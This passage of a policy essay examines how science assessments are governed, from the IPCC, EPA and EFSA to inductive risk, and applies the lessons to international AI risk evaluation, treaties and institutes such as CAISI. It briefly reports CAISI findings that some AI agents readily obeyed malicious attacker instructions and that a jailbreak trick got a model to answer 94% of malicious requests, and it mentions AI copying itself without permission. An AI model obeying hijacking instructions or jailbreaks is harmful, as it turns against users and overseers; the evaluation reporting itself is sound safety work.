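3. The authors assess the published research. Other experts review the first draft, and both experts and governments review the second.
4. Government delegates meet to approve the Summary for Policymakers line by line, with the authors present. The delegates accept the much longer underlying report as a whole, without debating its text in the same way.

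Governments must approve the summary by consensus, so a few determined ones can hold up a sentence or a chart. But the summary must stay consistent with the underlying report, and the authors are present to object to changes that would make it inconsistent. In practice, governments can remove a finding from the summary much more easily than they can insert a false one.

In April 2014, governments met in Berlin to approve the summary of a report on reducing emissions. The authors had drafted charts that grouped countries by income. These showed emissions growing quickly in upper-middle-income countries, a group that included China. Several developing countries objected, and the approved summary left out the charts that used those groups, though they stayed in the full report.

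The objection was more than an attempt to hide the facts. Governments were negotiating what became the Paris Agreement, and a country's income group might have been used to argue for giving it new obligations. The authors could also have grouped countries by region, emissions per person or total emissions since the industrial revolution, and each grouping would have drawn attention to different countries. Still, a minister who read only the summary missed a pattern that the authors had thought important.

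The text on international cooperation suffered more. Robert Stavins, a Harvard economist who helped to lead the chapter on it, complained in an open letter to the organisers that the delegates had removed almost three-quarters of the text. He said they could agree only by removing anything that made even one government uncomfortable. He did not think the underlying chapter had suffered in this way, and recommended reading it.

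Governments can also affect a report by deciding when it is due. In February 2025 they agreed in Hangzhou on outlines for the three main parts of the IPCC's next assessment, but not on a full timetable. Many governments, including the EU's members and small island states, wanted all three parts ready in time for the 2028 review of the world's progress that the Paris Agreement requires. Others, including India and Saudi Arabia, objected that a rushed schedule would make it harder for scientists from developing countries to take part. Governments met again in Lima that October and still did not agree on a timetable.

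The delay shows that the 2009 advice is weaker when it depends on many governments. Involving decision-makers early should make an assessment more useful, but some may prefer to receive it after the decision. For AI, a year's delay could matter more than a few lost charts, because developers would have replaced the assessed models by then.

The IPCC's best feature is probably the full report that the summary is based on. Governments help decide what the report covers and can comment on drafts, but scientists control the findings. Anyone who suspects that governments weakened the summary can check it against the full report.

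### When the government closes the office

The strongest evidence against placing assessors inside government comes from EPA, the agency that did most to put the Red Book into practice. Its Office of Research and Development, which did research for the whole agency and did not write regulations, ran the Integrated Risk Information System (IRIS). IRIS assessed the toxicity of chemicals and published the results for EPA's regulators and many others to use. It had most of the protections the Red Book committee wanted, including written assessments, guidelines and outside review.

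In July 2025 EPA announced it was eliminating its research office, which had employed about 1,500 people at the start of the year. The agency moved some of the scientists to offices that regulate chemicals, air and water, and created a smaller science office under the administrator, Lee Zeldin. EPA's leaders said this would save money and bring research closer to the agency's legal duties. The second reason is much like the argument for contact, and some of the moved scientists may well produce work that regulators find more useful. But the change left EPA without a large scientific office independent of the people who write its rules.

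The EPA office that regulates chemicals soon proposed to depart from the IRIS assessment of formaldehyde. IRIS had finally completed that assessment in August 2024, and had estimated the cancer risk on the assumption that even a very small dose adds a little to it. In December 2025 the office proposed to assume instead that people would be safe from cancer below the level that irritates the eyes and airways, and nearly doubled the concentration that EPA would treat as safe to breathe.

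The new approach may be right. Scientists have argued for decades about whether formaldehyde has a safe dose, and EPA could point to outside reviewers who favoured a threshold. But outsiders cannot easily tell whether the agency changed its mind because of the science or because its leaders wanted lighter rules. EPA faced the same suspicion over the same chemical in the early 1980s. This time a complete IRIS assessment exists to compare with the new one, so the written record the Red Book called for was useful even though it did not save the office.

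A separate organisation is not completely safe either, because a government can cut its budget or ignore its advice, but some are much harder to close. EPA's administrator could reorganise the research office without a new law, whereas the European Commission could not abolish EFSA without the agreement of the European Parliament and the member states. An international body belongs to even more governments. When President Trump ordered the United States to withdraw from the IPCC in January 2026, the other members carried on.

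An AI assessment body would be less likely than a climate one to survive an American withdrawal. Climate scientists can read published research whether or not the United States takes part, but anyone who wants to test an unreleased American model needs its developer's permission. A shared assessment would depend less on any one government if developers gave its assessors access directly as well as through their national institutes.

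### AI assessors inside ministries

Most of the public bodies that test advanced AI are part of government, as EPA's research office was, and two of them have much less legal protection than EFSA.

The UK AI Security Institute is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It can decide how to test a model and report what it finds, but it depends on developers to give it access voluntarily and has no power of its own to delay a release or order a fix. Ministers decide what to do with the results, and they can easily ask the institute for an explanation because it is in the same department.

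It also lets them change the institute's job. In February 2025 the government renamed it from the AI Safety Institute and said it would focus on serious risks with security implications, such as cyberattacks and chemical weapons, and not on bias or freedom of speech. This was legitimate by the reasoning of the later American committees, because elected politicians were choosing the questions they wanted answered. But a country that cares a lot about biased algorithms would have to look elsewhere for evidence.

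The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is in a similar position. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a Department of Commerce agency that develops measurements and standards and does not regulate AI companies. CAISI tests models under voluntary agreements with developers and cannot forbid a release. In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick gave it its present name and a new set of tasks, including guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments".

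That task makes CAISI a difficult partner in a shared assessment. Its tests may be excellent, but another government that used them to justify restricting an American model would be relying on a body whose job includes opposing such restrictions. Britain's agriculture ministry had a similar conflict during the BSE crisis because it had to protect both consumers and farmers.

The EU's AI Office can draw on the European Commission's much stronger powers. Under the AI Act, the Commission can demand documents from a developer and evaluate a model itself. If it finds a serious risk, it can require the developer to reduce that risk, and can ultimately restrict the model or order its withdrawal from the European market. The Act also allows fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and set August 2026 as the start date for these enforcement powers.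 The people who study the evidence can therefore work directly with the people who act on it.

The Act adds some distance between assessors and decision-makers through a scientific panel. The Commission selects up to 60 experts, who must be independent of AI developers. They advise the AI Office on evaluation methods and on which models may pose systemic risks, meaning risks large enough to affect the EU as a whole. If they suspect that a model poses such a risk, they can send the Commission a formal warning called a qualified alert.

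The Commission has to consider an alert from the panel, but decides for itself whether to investigate or act. The panel cannot compel a developer to hand over information. It has to ask the Commission, which may make the request if the panel can show that it needs the material. So although the experts are free to reach their own conclusions, they may need the regulator's help to get the evidence.

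## The case that value choices sit inside the assessment

Since the 1950s some philosophers have argued that nobody, however independent, can assess a risk without judging which mistakes would be worse. Outside review, written records and some distance from ministers protect scientists from other people's values, but they don't remove the scientists' own. If these philosophers are right, countries that share an assessment also take on some of the assessors' values, perhaps without knowing it.

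### How sure is sure enough

The standard version of the argument comes from Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*. People had often pointed out that scientists choose which problems to study and bring their prejudices to work. Rudner thought this was too weak, because a critic could reply that choosing a problem comes before the science and that good scientists keep their prejudices out of it. His own argument is about the reasoning itself:

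1. Scientists accept and reject hypotheses as part of their job.
2. Evidence never verifies a hypothesis completely.
3. A scientist who accepts a hypothesis has therefore decided that the evidence is strong enough.
4. How strong it has to be depends on how serious a mistake would be, which is an ethical question.

We would want to be very sure that a drug did not contain a lethal amount of poison before accepting that it was safe. We would accept less evidence that a batch of belt buckles had no defects. Rudner also wondered how sure the Manhattan Project scientists had needed to be, before the first atomic explosion, that it would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction.

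The philosopher Carl Hempel later gave the name inductive risk to the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis. A calculation shows how this risk can change a verdict. Suppose an assessor must call a substance either hazardous or harmless. Let *p* be the probability that it is harmful, *F* the loss from a false alarm and *M* the loss from a miss (calling a harmful substance harmless).

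Expected cost of calling it hazardous = (1 − p) × F

Expected cost of calling it harmless = p × M

The assessor should call it hazardous if that has the lower expected cost, which happens when:

p > F ÷ (F + M)

Suppose two assessors agree that the probability of harm is 0.3, but one thinks a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm and the other thinks they are equally bad.

| | A miss is nine times worse | Both are equally bad |
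|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 1 ÷ (1 + 9) = 0.1 | 1 ÷ (1 + 1) = 0.5 |
| Expected cost of "hazardous" | 0.7 × 1 = 0.7 | 0.7 × 1 = 0.7 |
| Expected cost of "harmless" | 0.3 × 9 = 2.7 | 0.3 × 1 = 0.3 |
| Verdict at p = 0.3 | Hazardous | Harmless |

Both assessors read the evidence the same way and did the arithmetic correctly. A government that heard only their verdicts would think they disagreed about the science.

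This is the same rule that gave countries A and B their break-even probabilities, with *F* as the cost of an unnecessary precaution and *F* + *M* as the damage if the harm happens. A government can properly use the rule, since weighing the two is its job. The problem arises when an assessor uses it first and passes on only the answer.

Scientists rarely do this sum, but they often rely on a convention that does something similar. In most animal studies, a difference between dosed and undosed animals counts as real if chance alone would produce one that large less than 5% of the time. Rudner quoted a statistics textbook saying there was "nothing sacred" about this level. Douglas (2000) explains in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* that a stricter standard produces fewer false alarms but more misses. Only a better study reduces both, and in the 1990s a two-year cancer study of just 200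 rats cost about $3 million.

The convention may have worked reasonably well, but it still balances the risk of harming people against the risk of burdening industry. American judges saw that regulators might need a different balance. Jasanoff (1992), in *Science, Politics, and the Renegotiation of Expertise at EPA*, recounts a 1976 air pollution case in which a federal appeals court told EPA it could act without "95% certainties".

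### Leaving the verdict to others

Many scientists and philosophers would rather keep ethical and political values out of scientific reasoning. On this view, which philosophers call the value-free ideal, society's values may influence what scientists study, how they treat their subjects and how people use the results, but should not influence what scientists conclude. In *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science*, Douglas connects the ideal to the 1930s and 1940s, when philosophers hoped to hold science above the brutal cultural conflicts of the time. The democratic argument for keeping decisions away from EFSA's experts also supports the ideal.

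Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, defended the ideal of value-free science. He agreed that accepting a hypothesis requires a value judgement, and concluded that scientists shouldn't accept hypotheses. In his view, they should report how probable each one is and let other people decide what to do.

His example was a batch of polio vaccine that might contain live virus. A doctor may want to give it to children, and a vet to pet monkeys. The evidence could be good enough for the monkeys and not for the children, so a scientist who declares the batch safe or unsafe will fail one of them. If the scientist gives a probability instead, each can make the right decision. This is very close to the case for a shared AI assessment, with countries A and B in place of the doctor and the vet.

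Rudner had anticipated this reply. He said that a scientist who reports a probability of 0.3 has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 0.3, and must have decided that the evidence for it was good enough. Jeffrey answered that scientists shouldn't accept hypotheses about probabilities either, but he considered the objection one of the most serious his theory faced. He also admitted that there was no satisfactory theory of how evidence determines a probability, and that physics books present Maxwell's equations without giving a probability that they are true. He thought such difficulties might be fatal to his account, but would not make Rudner's correct.

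Rudner's objection has logical merit but often makes little practical difference. If the assessor reports 0.3 when 0.25 would have been better, the error matters only to a government whose threshold lies between the two numbers. Assessors can reduce the problem further by giving a range. The philosopher Gregor Betz has defended the value-free ideal in roughly this way, arguing that scientists can hedge their claims until hardly any doubt about them remains.

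But a range can be too wide to settle a decision, as it was for countries A and B, so at some point the assessors have to stop hedging. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, agrees with critics that Rudner's argument is flawed but thinks his conclusion still holds, for practical reasons, for scientists who advise governments. One reason is the form in which officials want advice. An adviser who has to describe a risk as "low" or "medium" must round a borderline case up or down, and rounding up is safer if understating the risk would be worse than overstating it.

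Jeffrey's argument is the stronger one for this last stage of an assessment. A shared body can publish probabilities and ranges, avoid verdicts, and leave most of the weighing to governments. But Jeffrey's scientist starts with a test result that gives a definite probability, while most risk assessors have to make many choices before they have one.

### Three readings of the same rat livers

Douglas showed this with dioxin, a toxic pollutant. In 1978 Richard Kociba and other toxicologists at Dow Chemical published a two-year study in which they fed rats three different doses. Regulators relied on it heavily, especially on the liver tumours in the female rats. Pathologists have since gone back to the original microscope slides and counted the tumours again:

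- Kociba's team made the first count, in 1978.
- Robert Squire made the second for EPA in 1980 and got different numbers.
- Seven pathologists made the third in 1990, at the request of the paper industry, using a newer system for classifying liver damage. They still couldn't agree on some slides and settled them by majority vote, with four votes out of seven counting as a consensus.

Years after a dioxin experiment on rats, experts re-examined the original slides and disagreed about which growths were cancerous. The third count of cancers made dioxin look less dangerous, and the state of Maine relaxed its rules.

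A pathologist who treats every doubtful growth as harmless will miss some cancers, but treating them all as cancer will raise false alarms. Studies usually hide which animals received the chemical, so that any bias affects all the groups equally. That didn't fully work here because the two higher doses had visibly poisoned the livers. An experienced pathologist could recognise those slides, which included most of the doubtful cases.

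The assessors then had to estimate what happens at doses lower than the rats received. The rats on the lowest dose did not have significantly more tumours than the undosed ones. One explanation is that dioxin causes liver cancer only by poisoning the liver, which then grows new cells too fast. In that case a dose too small to poison the liver should be safe. At the middle dose, eight of the nine livers with cancer showed signs of poisoning.

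The other explanation is that the study was too small. With only 50 female rats at each dose, it could not have detected one extra cancer per hundred animals. The same rate in a city of a million people would mean 10,000 extra cancers. Dioxin also promotes tumours in other organs, which suggests liver poisoning may not be the whole explanation.

Douglas considered both readings plausible. Countries that assumed dioxin had a safe threshold allowed about 100 times as much of it in the environment as countries, such as the United States, that assumed it had no threshold. An assessor who wrongly assumes a threshold leaves people unprotected, while one who wrongly assumes there isn't one makes industry pay for unnecessary controls. Douglas concluded that scientists had to weigh those consequences when choosing between the readings.

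Defenders of the value-free ideal, such as Ernan McMullin in 1982, answered this kind of argument by saying that the consequences were a matter for the people who applied the science. Douglas replied that those people often never learn about the choice. For example, a minister who receives a dioxin limit can't tell that four pathologists outvoted three.

The assessors could give the minister the result under each assumption. Three tumour counts and two ways of extrapolating make six results, which a government could manage. But ten choices with two options each would make 1,024, and a long assessment may involve more than ten. Many choices hardly affect the answer, though, and assessors can find the ones that matter by changing them one at a time. If one choice moves the limit by a factor of 100, governments should see the result both ways.

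Much of Jeffrey's position therefore still holds. Two countries that disagree about whether dioxin has a safe dose can't share a single limit, but they can share the rat study, the slides and a report that works through both possibilities. They can't easily correct for choices that nobody noticed because all the assessors had the same training, or for experiments that nobody ran. AI evaluators face similar choices because a test score supports wider conclusions only with additional assumptions, as *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) points out.

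Douglas limited the role that values should play. The consequences of error hardly matter when scientists are almost certain, or when nothing outside the laboratory depends on the answer. Values may affect how much evidence a scientist asks for, but they are not evidence themselves, so wanting a chemical to be safe is no reason to believe that it is.

It can be hard to tell from outside whether a scientist has respected that limit. In the formaldehyde dispute under Anne Gorsuch, for example, new EPA staff rewrote the agency's summary of the evidence. According to Mayo (1988), they deleted the highest risk estimates. They also gave less weight to the studies that had found cancer in rats and more to studies of people that had not. Concern about false alarms can't justify deleting estimates. The change in weighting is harder to judge, because a scientist might honestly find human studies more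 convincing.

### The aspartame count

Millstone and Dawson (2019), in *EFSA's toxicological assessment of aspartame*, went through the European Food Safety Authority's whole 2013 review of the sweetener aspartame to look for a pattern in which studies the experts believed. The review had kept the acceptable daily intake (ADI) at 40 mg per kg of body weight.

Millstone and Dawson sorted the 154 studies in the main section on toxicity by whether their results suggested any harm. Then they worked out from the text whether EFSA's panel had treated each study as reliable. The panel had accepted 62 of the 81 studies that found no harm and none of the 73 that suggested harm.

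EFSA disagreed with nearly every number. Kass and Lodi (2020), in *Letter to the editor regarding the article 'EFSA's toxicological assessment of aspartame'*, gave the agency's own count, which included only original studies it considered relevant.

| | Studies | Treated as reliable | Treated as unreliable |
|---|---|---|---|
| No harm found, Millstone and Dawson | 81 | 62 (77%) | 19 (23%) |
| No harm found, EFSA | 78 | 51 (65%) | 27 (35%) |
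| Possible harm found, Millstone and Dawson | 73 | 0 (0%) | 73 (100%) |
| Possible harm found, EFSA | 37 | 21 (57%) | 16 (43%) |

Kass and Lodi rejected the charge of bias and added that the panel had chosen its methods beforehand and published them. By EFSA's figures, the panel was only slightly harder on the studies that suggested harm.

Millstone and Dawson (2020), in *Why did EFSA not reduce its ADI for aspartame*, replied that they had listed every study with their reasons, while EFSA had published only totals. They also thought the new figures meant that EFSA should have lowered the ADI. The ADI came from dividing a no-effect level of 4,000 mg per kg by the usual factor of 100. Millstone and Dawson knew of only five studies that had found harm solely above that level, so if the panel had believed 21 studies that suggested harm, at least 16 must have found it at lower doses.

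This is a good question but not quite a proof, because it assumes that EFSA's 21 studies are among Millstone and Dawson's 73 and that both sides classified them the same way. EFSA told Millstone in 2014 that the harmful effects typically appeared above the no-effect level. A panel can also trust a study and still think the change it found is harmless to the animal. Without EFSA's list, outsiders can't check any of this.

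Even if Millstone and Dawson counted correctly, 73 rejections out of 73 would not by themselves show that the panel was biased. They counted a study as suggesting harm if any one of its measurements showed a problem. A study that makes 20 unrelated measurements, each tested at the 5% significance level, has a 64% chance of finding at least one apparent effect of a harmless substance. If aspartame is harmless, a good panel should reject many of the studies that suggest harm. Millstone and Dawson themselves said that an even-handed panel needn't reject equal numbers of studies from each side.

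Their better evidence is about the standards the panel used. The Ramazzini Institute in Italy tested aspartame on 1,800 rats, compared with about 400 animals in a conventional study, and let the rats live beyond the usual two years. It reported more tumours at higher doses. EFSA and other official bodies discounted the result, partly because many of the old rats had lung infections, although the undosed rats had them about as often.

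The panel was more forgiving of the manufacturer's studies from the 1970s. An American official who had helped review three of them told the Senate in 1987 that they were "woefully inadequate". The records for one of the three listed an animal as dead and then as alive again. In Millstone and Dawson's reading, the panel still treated at least one of the three as reliable evidence of safety.

Aspartame may well be safe at the permitted level. In 2023 JECFA reviewed newer evidence and kept the same ADI, although the World Health Organization's cancer agency classified the sweetener as possibly carcinogenic. But a panel can reach the right answer by doubtful methods, and other countries need to see the methods to rely on its work. If EFSA had published a table showing how much weight it gave each study and why, a more cautious government could have changed the weights and recalculated the limit.

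### Setting the assumptions in advance

Millstone proposes a more ambitious remedy, in which policymakers openly set the policy assumptions behind an assessment before the scientists begin. In his March 2026 slides, *In regulatory policy-making, how do, and should, science and politics interact?*, he compares this with two other models of scientific advice. In the first, the facts determine the policy. In the second, which he associates with the Red Book, scientists assess the risk and politicians then add their values. He thinks both are wrong because policy assumptions have already shaped the assessment by the time the politicians see it.

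The Red Book called these assumptions risk assessment policy. For dioxin, a government might tell its assessors to assume there is no safe dose unless strong evidence shows one. For aspartame, it might tell them to apply the same quality tests to every study, whatever the study found. Voters could then blame the government for the instruction, whereas now they may not know that anyone made a choice.

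Governments have already agreed to this in principle. The Codex Alimentarius Commission's working principles make the choice of risk assessment policy part of risk management. Under them, managers should settle the policy before the assessment begins, after hearing from the assessors and everyone else concerned, and should tell the assessors as clearly as they can what they want from them. According to Millstone, all the Commission's members agreed in July 2007 that national authorities would work in the same way.

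Millstone says the European Commission, the EU's member states, Britain and the United States do not do so. He thinks scientists usually make these choices themselves, although they have no democratic mandate to make them and some have ties to the companies involved. The recent European assessment of TFA fits part of his complaint, because the experts used their own judgement to choose the extra safety factor of 5.

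But "not followed" is too strong a description of the whole system. Codex has written a policy of this kind for JECFA's work on veterinary drugs. EU law also requires companies to show that a sweetener is safe before they can sell it, so lawmakers have at least decided that a sweetener with no safety evidence stays off the market. They have said much less about what assessors should do when dozens of studies conflict.

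Instructions that covered everything would be hard to write. Kociba's team couldn't have known in advance which liver slides would be doubtful, and the experts were still revising their categories years later. A government could also abuse the power to give instructions, for example by telling its scientists to ignore any study with an unusual design, though it would have to do so in public.

An international body must also decide which government's instructions to follow. If one country wants assessors to presume that a substance has no safe dose and another wants them to presume that it has one, a single policy will overrule one of them or be too vague to guide anybody. The assessors could instead follow two or three policies and publish a result for each. This wouldn't take much more work than a single assessment, because the experiments and the reading would be the same.

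### Who decides what counts as science

Millstone's plan assumes that people can agree on which parts of an assessment are policy. Sheila Jasanoff, who studies how governments use scientific advice, doubts that anyone can settle this beforehand. In *Expertise and Regulatory Science*, she says that the boundary between science and policy "is not predetermined" and that advisers and officials create it as they work.

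The boundary between science and policy matters because it determines whether scientists or officials have the power to answer a question. In disputes over cancer-causing chemicals, Jasanoff found that scientists, officials and interest groups all used terms like "risk assessment" and "risk management" to assign questions to whichever side suited them. A company that expects a friendly panel of scientists will call the choice of a dioxin model pure science, while opponents with more allies in government may call it politics.

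In *Procedural Choices in Regulatory Science*, Jasanoff (1993) compared two reviews for the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The first concerned sulfites, preservatives that had caused severe and sometimes fatal reactions in sensitive people. An expert panel drafted a report recommending warning labels, then held a public meeting with consumer groups, the food industry and other scientists. The panel changed its mind and recommended banning sulfites on some foods, such as fresh vegetables in salad bars. The FDA agreed, and there was no serious opposition.

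The second was an earlier review of aspartame, in 1980. The FDA set up a board of three scientists who questioned other scientists, much as judges would, and considered only the scientific evidence. The board brought the disagreements into the open and concluded that aspartame needed more testing for brain tumours. Critics accused its members of bias, and the FDA approved the sweetener for some uses without waiting for the tests. Jasanoff thought the board had been too strictly separated from the decision to be useful.

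The sulfites panel recommended a ban, which by the usual definitions is part of the regulator's job, and it was more successful than the aspartame board. But Jasanoff judged success largely by whether people accepted the result, and they might accept a bad result. The aspartame board's advice to run more tests may have been right even though the FDA ignored it. Two cases are also too few to show that the sulfites panel succeeded because it was open to policy, especially since banning sulfites on salad bars threatened a much smaller business than delaying a new sweetener did.

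Jasanoff's work is also a reason to be careful with Millstone's remedy of publishing all the assumptions. She found that opponents with money or ideology at stake can undermine almost any assessment by exposing its assumptions, until nobody agrees on what the evidence means. Publishing the assumptions makes that easier. Hiding them would be worse, because opponents would find some anyway, but assessors who publish their assumptions need to explain why those assumptions are reasonable.

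The kind of negotiation that worked for sulfites would be harder between countries. The sulfites panel could hear from the main American interests at a public meeting, and one agency then decided under one body of law. An international panel would have to hear from people in many countries who want different things from it, and the governments that can send the most experts would have the most say over which questions count as scientific.

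## The case for common limits, and the case for national control

Some people would welcome a shared assessment of AI risks but don't want each country to decide separately what to do about them. They point out that harm from AI can cross borders, so one government's decision may put everybody else at risk. Others want governments to make their own assessments as well as their own decisions, because much of the evidence is secret or gives them an advantage over their rivals.

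### When one country's rules expose another

Countries A and B each faced an expected loss of $100 million from an AI model. Country A paid $60 million to prevent its loss, and country B did nothing because prevention would have cost it $300 million. Both decisions made sense, but only because each country's precautions would protect just its own people.

If the model's developer is instead in country B, and criminals there can use the model to attack computers in country A, keeping the model off A's own market no longer helps.

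| Country A's expected cost | Harm stays at home | Harm crosses the border |
|---|---|---|
| Country A takes the precaution | 60 million | 60 + 100 = 160 million |
| Country A does nothing | 100 million | 100 million |
| Better choice | Act | Do nothing |

Country A still wants protection but can no longer get it. In practice, a ban at home would stop some of the attacks, and it would be worth 60 million if it prevented at least 60% of the expected loss.

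Country B could protect everybody by making the developer add safeguards, but it weighs the 300 million only against its own loss of 100 million. With two countries, doing nothing happens to be right even for both together, because their combined loss is 200 million. If the model threatens *n* countries equally, the precaution is worth its cost to all of them when:

p × L × n > C

The four countries' combined loss is 400 million, so country B should act. Counting the other three countries' losses lowers its break-even probability from 3% to 0.75%. A shared assessment can report those losses, but it can't make country B include them in its decision.

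The other three could pay country B to act. If each gave 70 million, country B would pay the remaining 90 million to avoid a loss of 100 million, and all four would gain. But each of the three would rather let the other two pay. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) describes the same difficulty among AI companies, where a few bear the cost of caution and everyone shares the benefit. It cites experiments based on climate change, in which players lose money unless the group contributes enough to stay clear of a danger point. When the players didn't know exactly where that point was, their contributions collapsed, even among people who wanted to cooperate.

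Those experiments point to a problem for scientists who honestly report a wide range of estimates, because the range gives every government a reason to wait. But governments have more options than players in a short game, since they can sign treaties and deal with each other for decades. Mengesha's remedy leaves the decisions separate. Companies, governments and others would file advance plans for what they would do if particular things went wrong, so that nobody had to guess what the others would do.

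One country's decision to allow a risky food rarely endangers people in other countries. A government that objects to a drug residue in beef can test shipments and turn away the ones that fail. If its neighbour allows the drug, the neighbour's consumers take the risk. Border inspections usually work for food, with exceptions such as farm bacteria that become resistant to antibiotics and then spread abroad. They don't work on an AI agent that operates over the internet, or on model weights that people have already downloaded.

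In *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance*, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2025) argue that national or regional rules alone can't control AI. They led the study for the World Internet Conference, an organisation based in China. The argument is stronger than the figures they cite for it. Of the 11,079 cyber incidents that the EU's cybersecurity agency recorded in the year to June 2024, only 322 (under 3%) affected more than one member state, and the count doesn't show where the attackers were or whether they used AI.

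### Treaties and red lines

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviewed the treaties that researchers had proposed since 2023. It found two main reasons for wanting a treaty besides cross-border harm. A country that fears falling behind may neglect safety, and checking that countries keep their promises takes international cooperation because the supply chain for AI chips is global.

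Most of the proposals would regulate any model trained with more than a set amount of computing, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic steps of computer arithmetic. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil put the limit at 10²¹ FLOP. The campaign group PauseAI put it at 10²⁵, ten thousand times higher and the same level at which the EU AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk. Some proposals add a second limit, above which only a joint international laboratory could build models, and a third, above which nobody could.

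A limit on computing power avoids many disputes about assessment, because inspectors can count chips without agreeing on how dangerous a model is. In this it resembles the Delaney clause, which bans food additives based on hazard alone. But computing power is only a rough guide to danger. As developers find more efficient methods, they need less of it to build an equally capable model, so the limit has to keep falling. Two researchers quoted in the review thought governments might have to revise it every couple of months, while Miotti and Wasil's treaty only requires its members to meet once a year.

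Scholefield and colleagues propose a treaty under which crossing the computing limit would trigger audits. An international network of AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could pause development if it found the risks unacceptable. The institutes would then be regulators as well as testers, and would decide for every country which risks were unacceptable. Scholefield and colleagues also concede that the science of evaluation is immature, and they quote the UK institute's view that its tests can't certify a system as safe. Miotti and Wasil would deal with weak tests by making developers prove that a model is safe. This would reduce the chance of missing a danger but also block some harmless models, and countries disagree about how much blocking them matters.

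A red line is simpler than a threshold because it forbids something outright. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. They didn't need a shared estimate of the risk, because neither would accept any chance of a machine starting a nuclear war. In September 2025, more than 200 prominent people signed the Global Call for AI Red Lines, which asked governments to agree on prohibitions by the end of 2026. Some of the suggested lines would still require testing. For example, a ban on AI that can copy itself without permission would be of little use until testers could tell whether a given model has that ability.

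### The Manchester Compact

The British government wants to negotiate an agreement of this kind during its presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027. On 30 November 2026 the prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on countries to accept that "humans must always retain control over AI systems". The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out four "guardrails" for what Burnham calls a Manchester Compact:

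- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open with governments and the public about the risks, and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check that developers are managing those risks.
- AI serves purposes such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

The four guardrails are much softer than Burnham's red-line language. The second and third are about producing and sharing evidence, which supporters of separate decisions also want. None has a threshold or a penalty, so governments with very different laws could sign. That would make an agreement easier to reach, but it wouldn't change country B's calculation. More detail may come soon, because the UK AI Security Institute is due to publish proposed international standards before the next G20 meeting in Miami.

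The institute has several roles in this plan. It warned Burnham about the risks in a letter, which he asked it to publish, and it is now preparing the standards. Burnham has also offered the institute's expertise to other countries. According to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), the institute found "significant limitations" in current safety methods and no reliable proof that they will work on more powerful systems. This advice is probably sound, and the institute's closeness to ministers helped it reach the prime minister quickly. But a sceptical foreign government may notice that the institute's warning and the prime minister's diplomatic plan appeared on the same day.

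*Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Burnham has presented Britain as an "honest broker". But Britain has no dedicated AI law, and *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (Business Quarter, 2026) reports that the government wants the international agreement first, despite pressure from Parliament. The larger obstacles are abroad. *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (Enikos, 2026), a Greek summary of Politico's reporting, lists American reservations, Chinese ambitions and a very tight timetable.

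### Why governments want their own assessments

To test whether a model could help someone attack a power grid, evaluators need to know where the grid is weak. No government will give that information to an international panel that includes its rivals' experts. Evaluators also keep some test questions secret so that developers can't train their models on the answers. The results show which country is ahead, and governments may prefer to keep that to themselves.

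The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) published a report in November on the use of Chinese models in the American economy. Its fifth finding is that these models can differ from others in ways that "ordinary evaluations may not detect", and the report has a classified annex. Secret evidence may be a good reason for the American government to act, but other governments can't assess it, and neither can an American company that has to replace a model because of it.

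CAISI, the American evaluation body, openly promotes American interests. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) announced technical advice on testing that ten members had agreed on. It also said that CAISI takes part to promote practices that "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence", and that in future discussions CAISI would "advocate for U.S. interests" and for good measurement. These two aims are compatible as long as good measurement suits the United States, but CAISI's partners can't know what it would do with a result that conflicted with U.S. interests.

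CAISI has since moved closer to the politicians. By October 2026 it had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. That month, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House. A White House official said the centre's leaders needed to be nearer to where AI decisions were made.

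### CAISI's tests of Chinese models

CAISI's published evaluations are the best evidence of whether a body with these loyalties can still measure things well. President Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 told it to evaluate leading Chinese models, and it began with three from the company DeepSeek. It compared them with four American models on 19 sets of tests, some public and some private. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* gives the main results:

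- The best American model solved over 20% more of the software and hacking tasks than the best DeepSeek model.
- AI agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely as the leading American ones to obey malicious instructions from an attacker.
- With a common trick for getting around safeguards, that model answered 94% of plainly malicious requests, against 8% for the American models.
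- The DeepSeek models repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives.

The last figure sounds more dramatic than the rates behind it. *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025) reports that one DeepSeek model repeated such narratives in 5% of its answers in English and 12% in Chinese, compared with 2% to 3% for the American models. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, introduced the results as a comparison of "American vs. adversary AI" and concluded that relying on foreign AI was dangerous. A test can show that a model is easy to hijack, but the decision to rely on it also depends on the price, the alternatives and how the buyer will use it. A country that distrusts American companies could reach a different conclusion from the same numbers.

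CAISI's later work is more careful. CAISI (2026) evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro with a method borrowed from school examinations, which treats models as students and tasks as questions. If a model has ability θ and a task has difficulty δ, the chance of success is:

P = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

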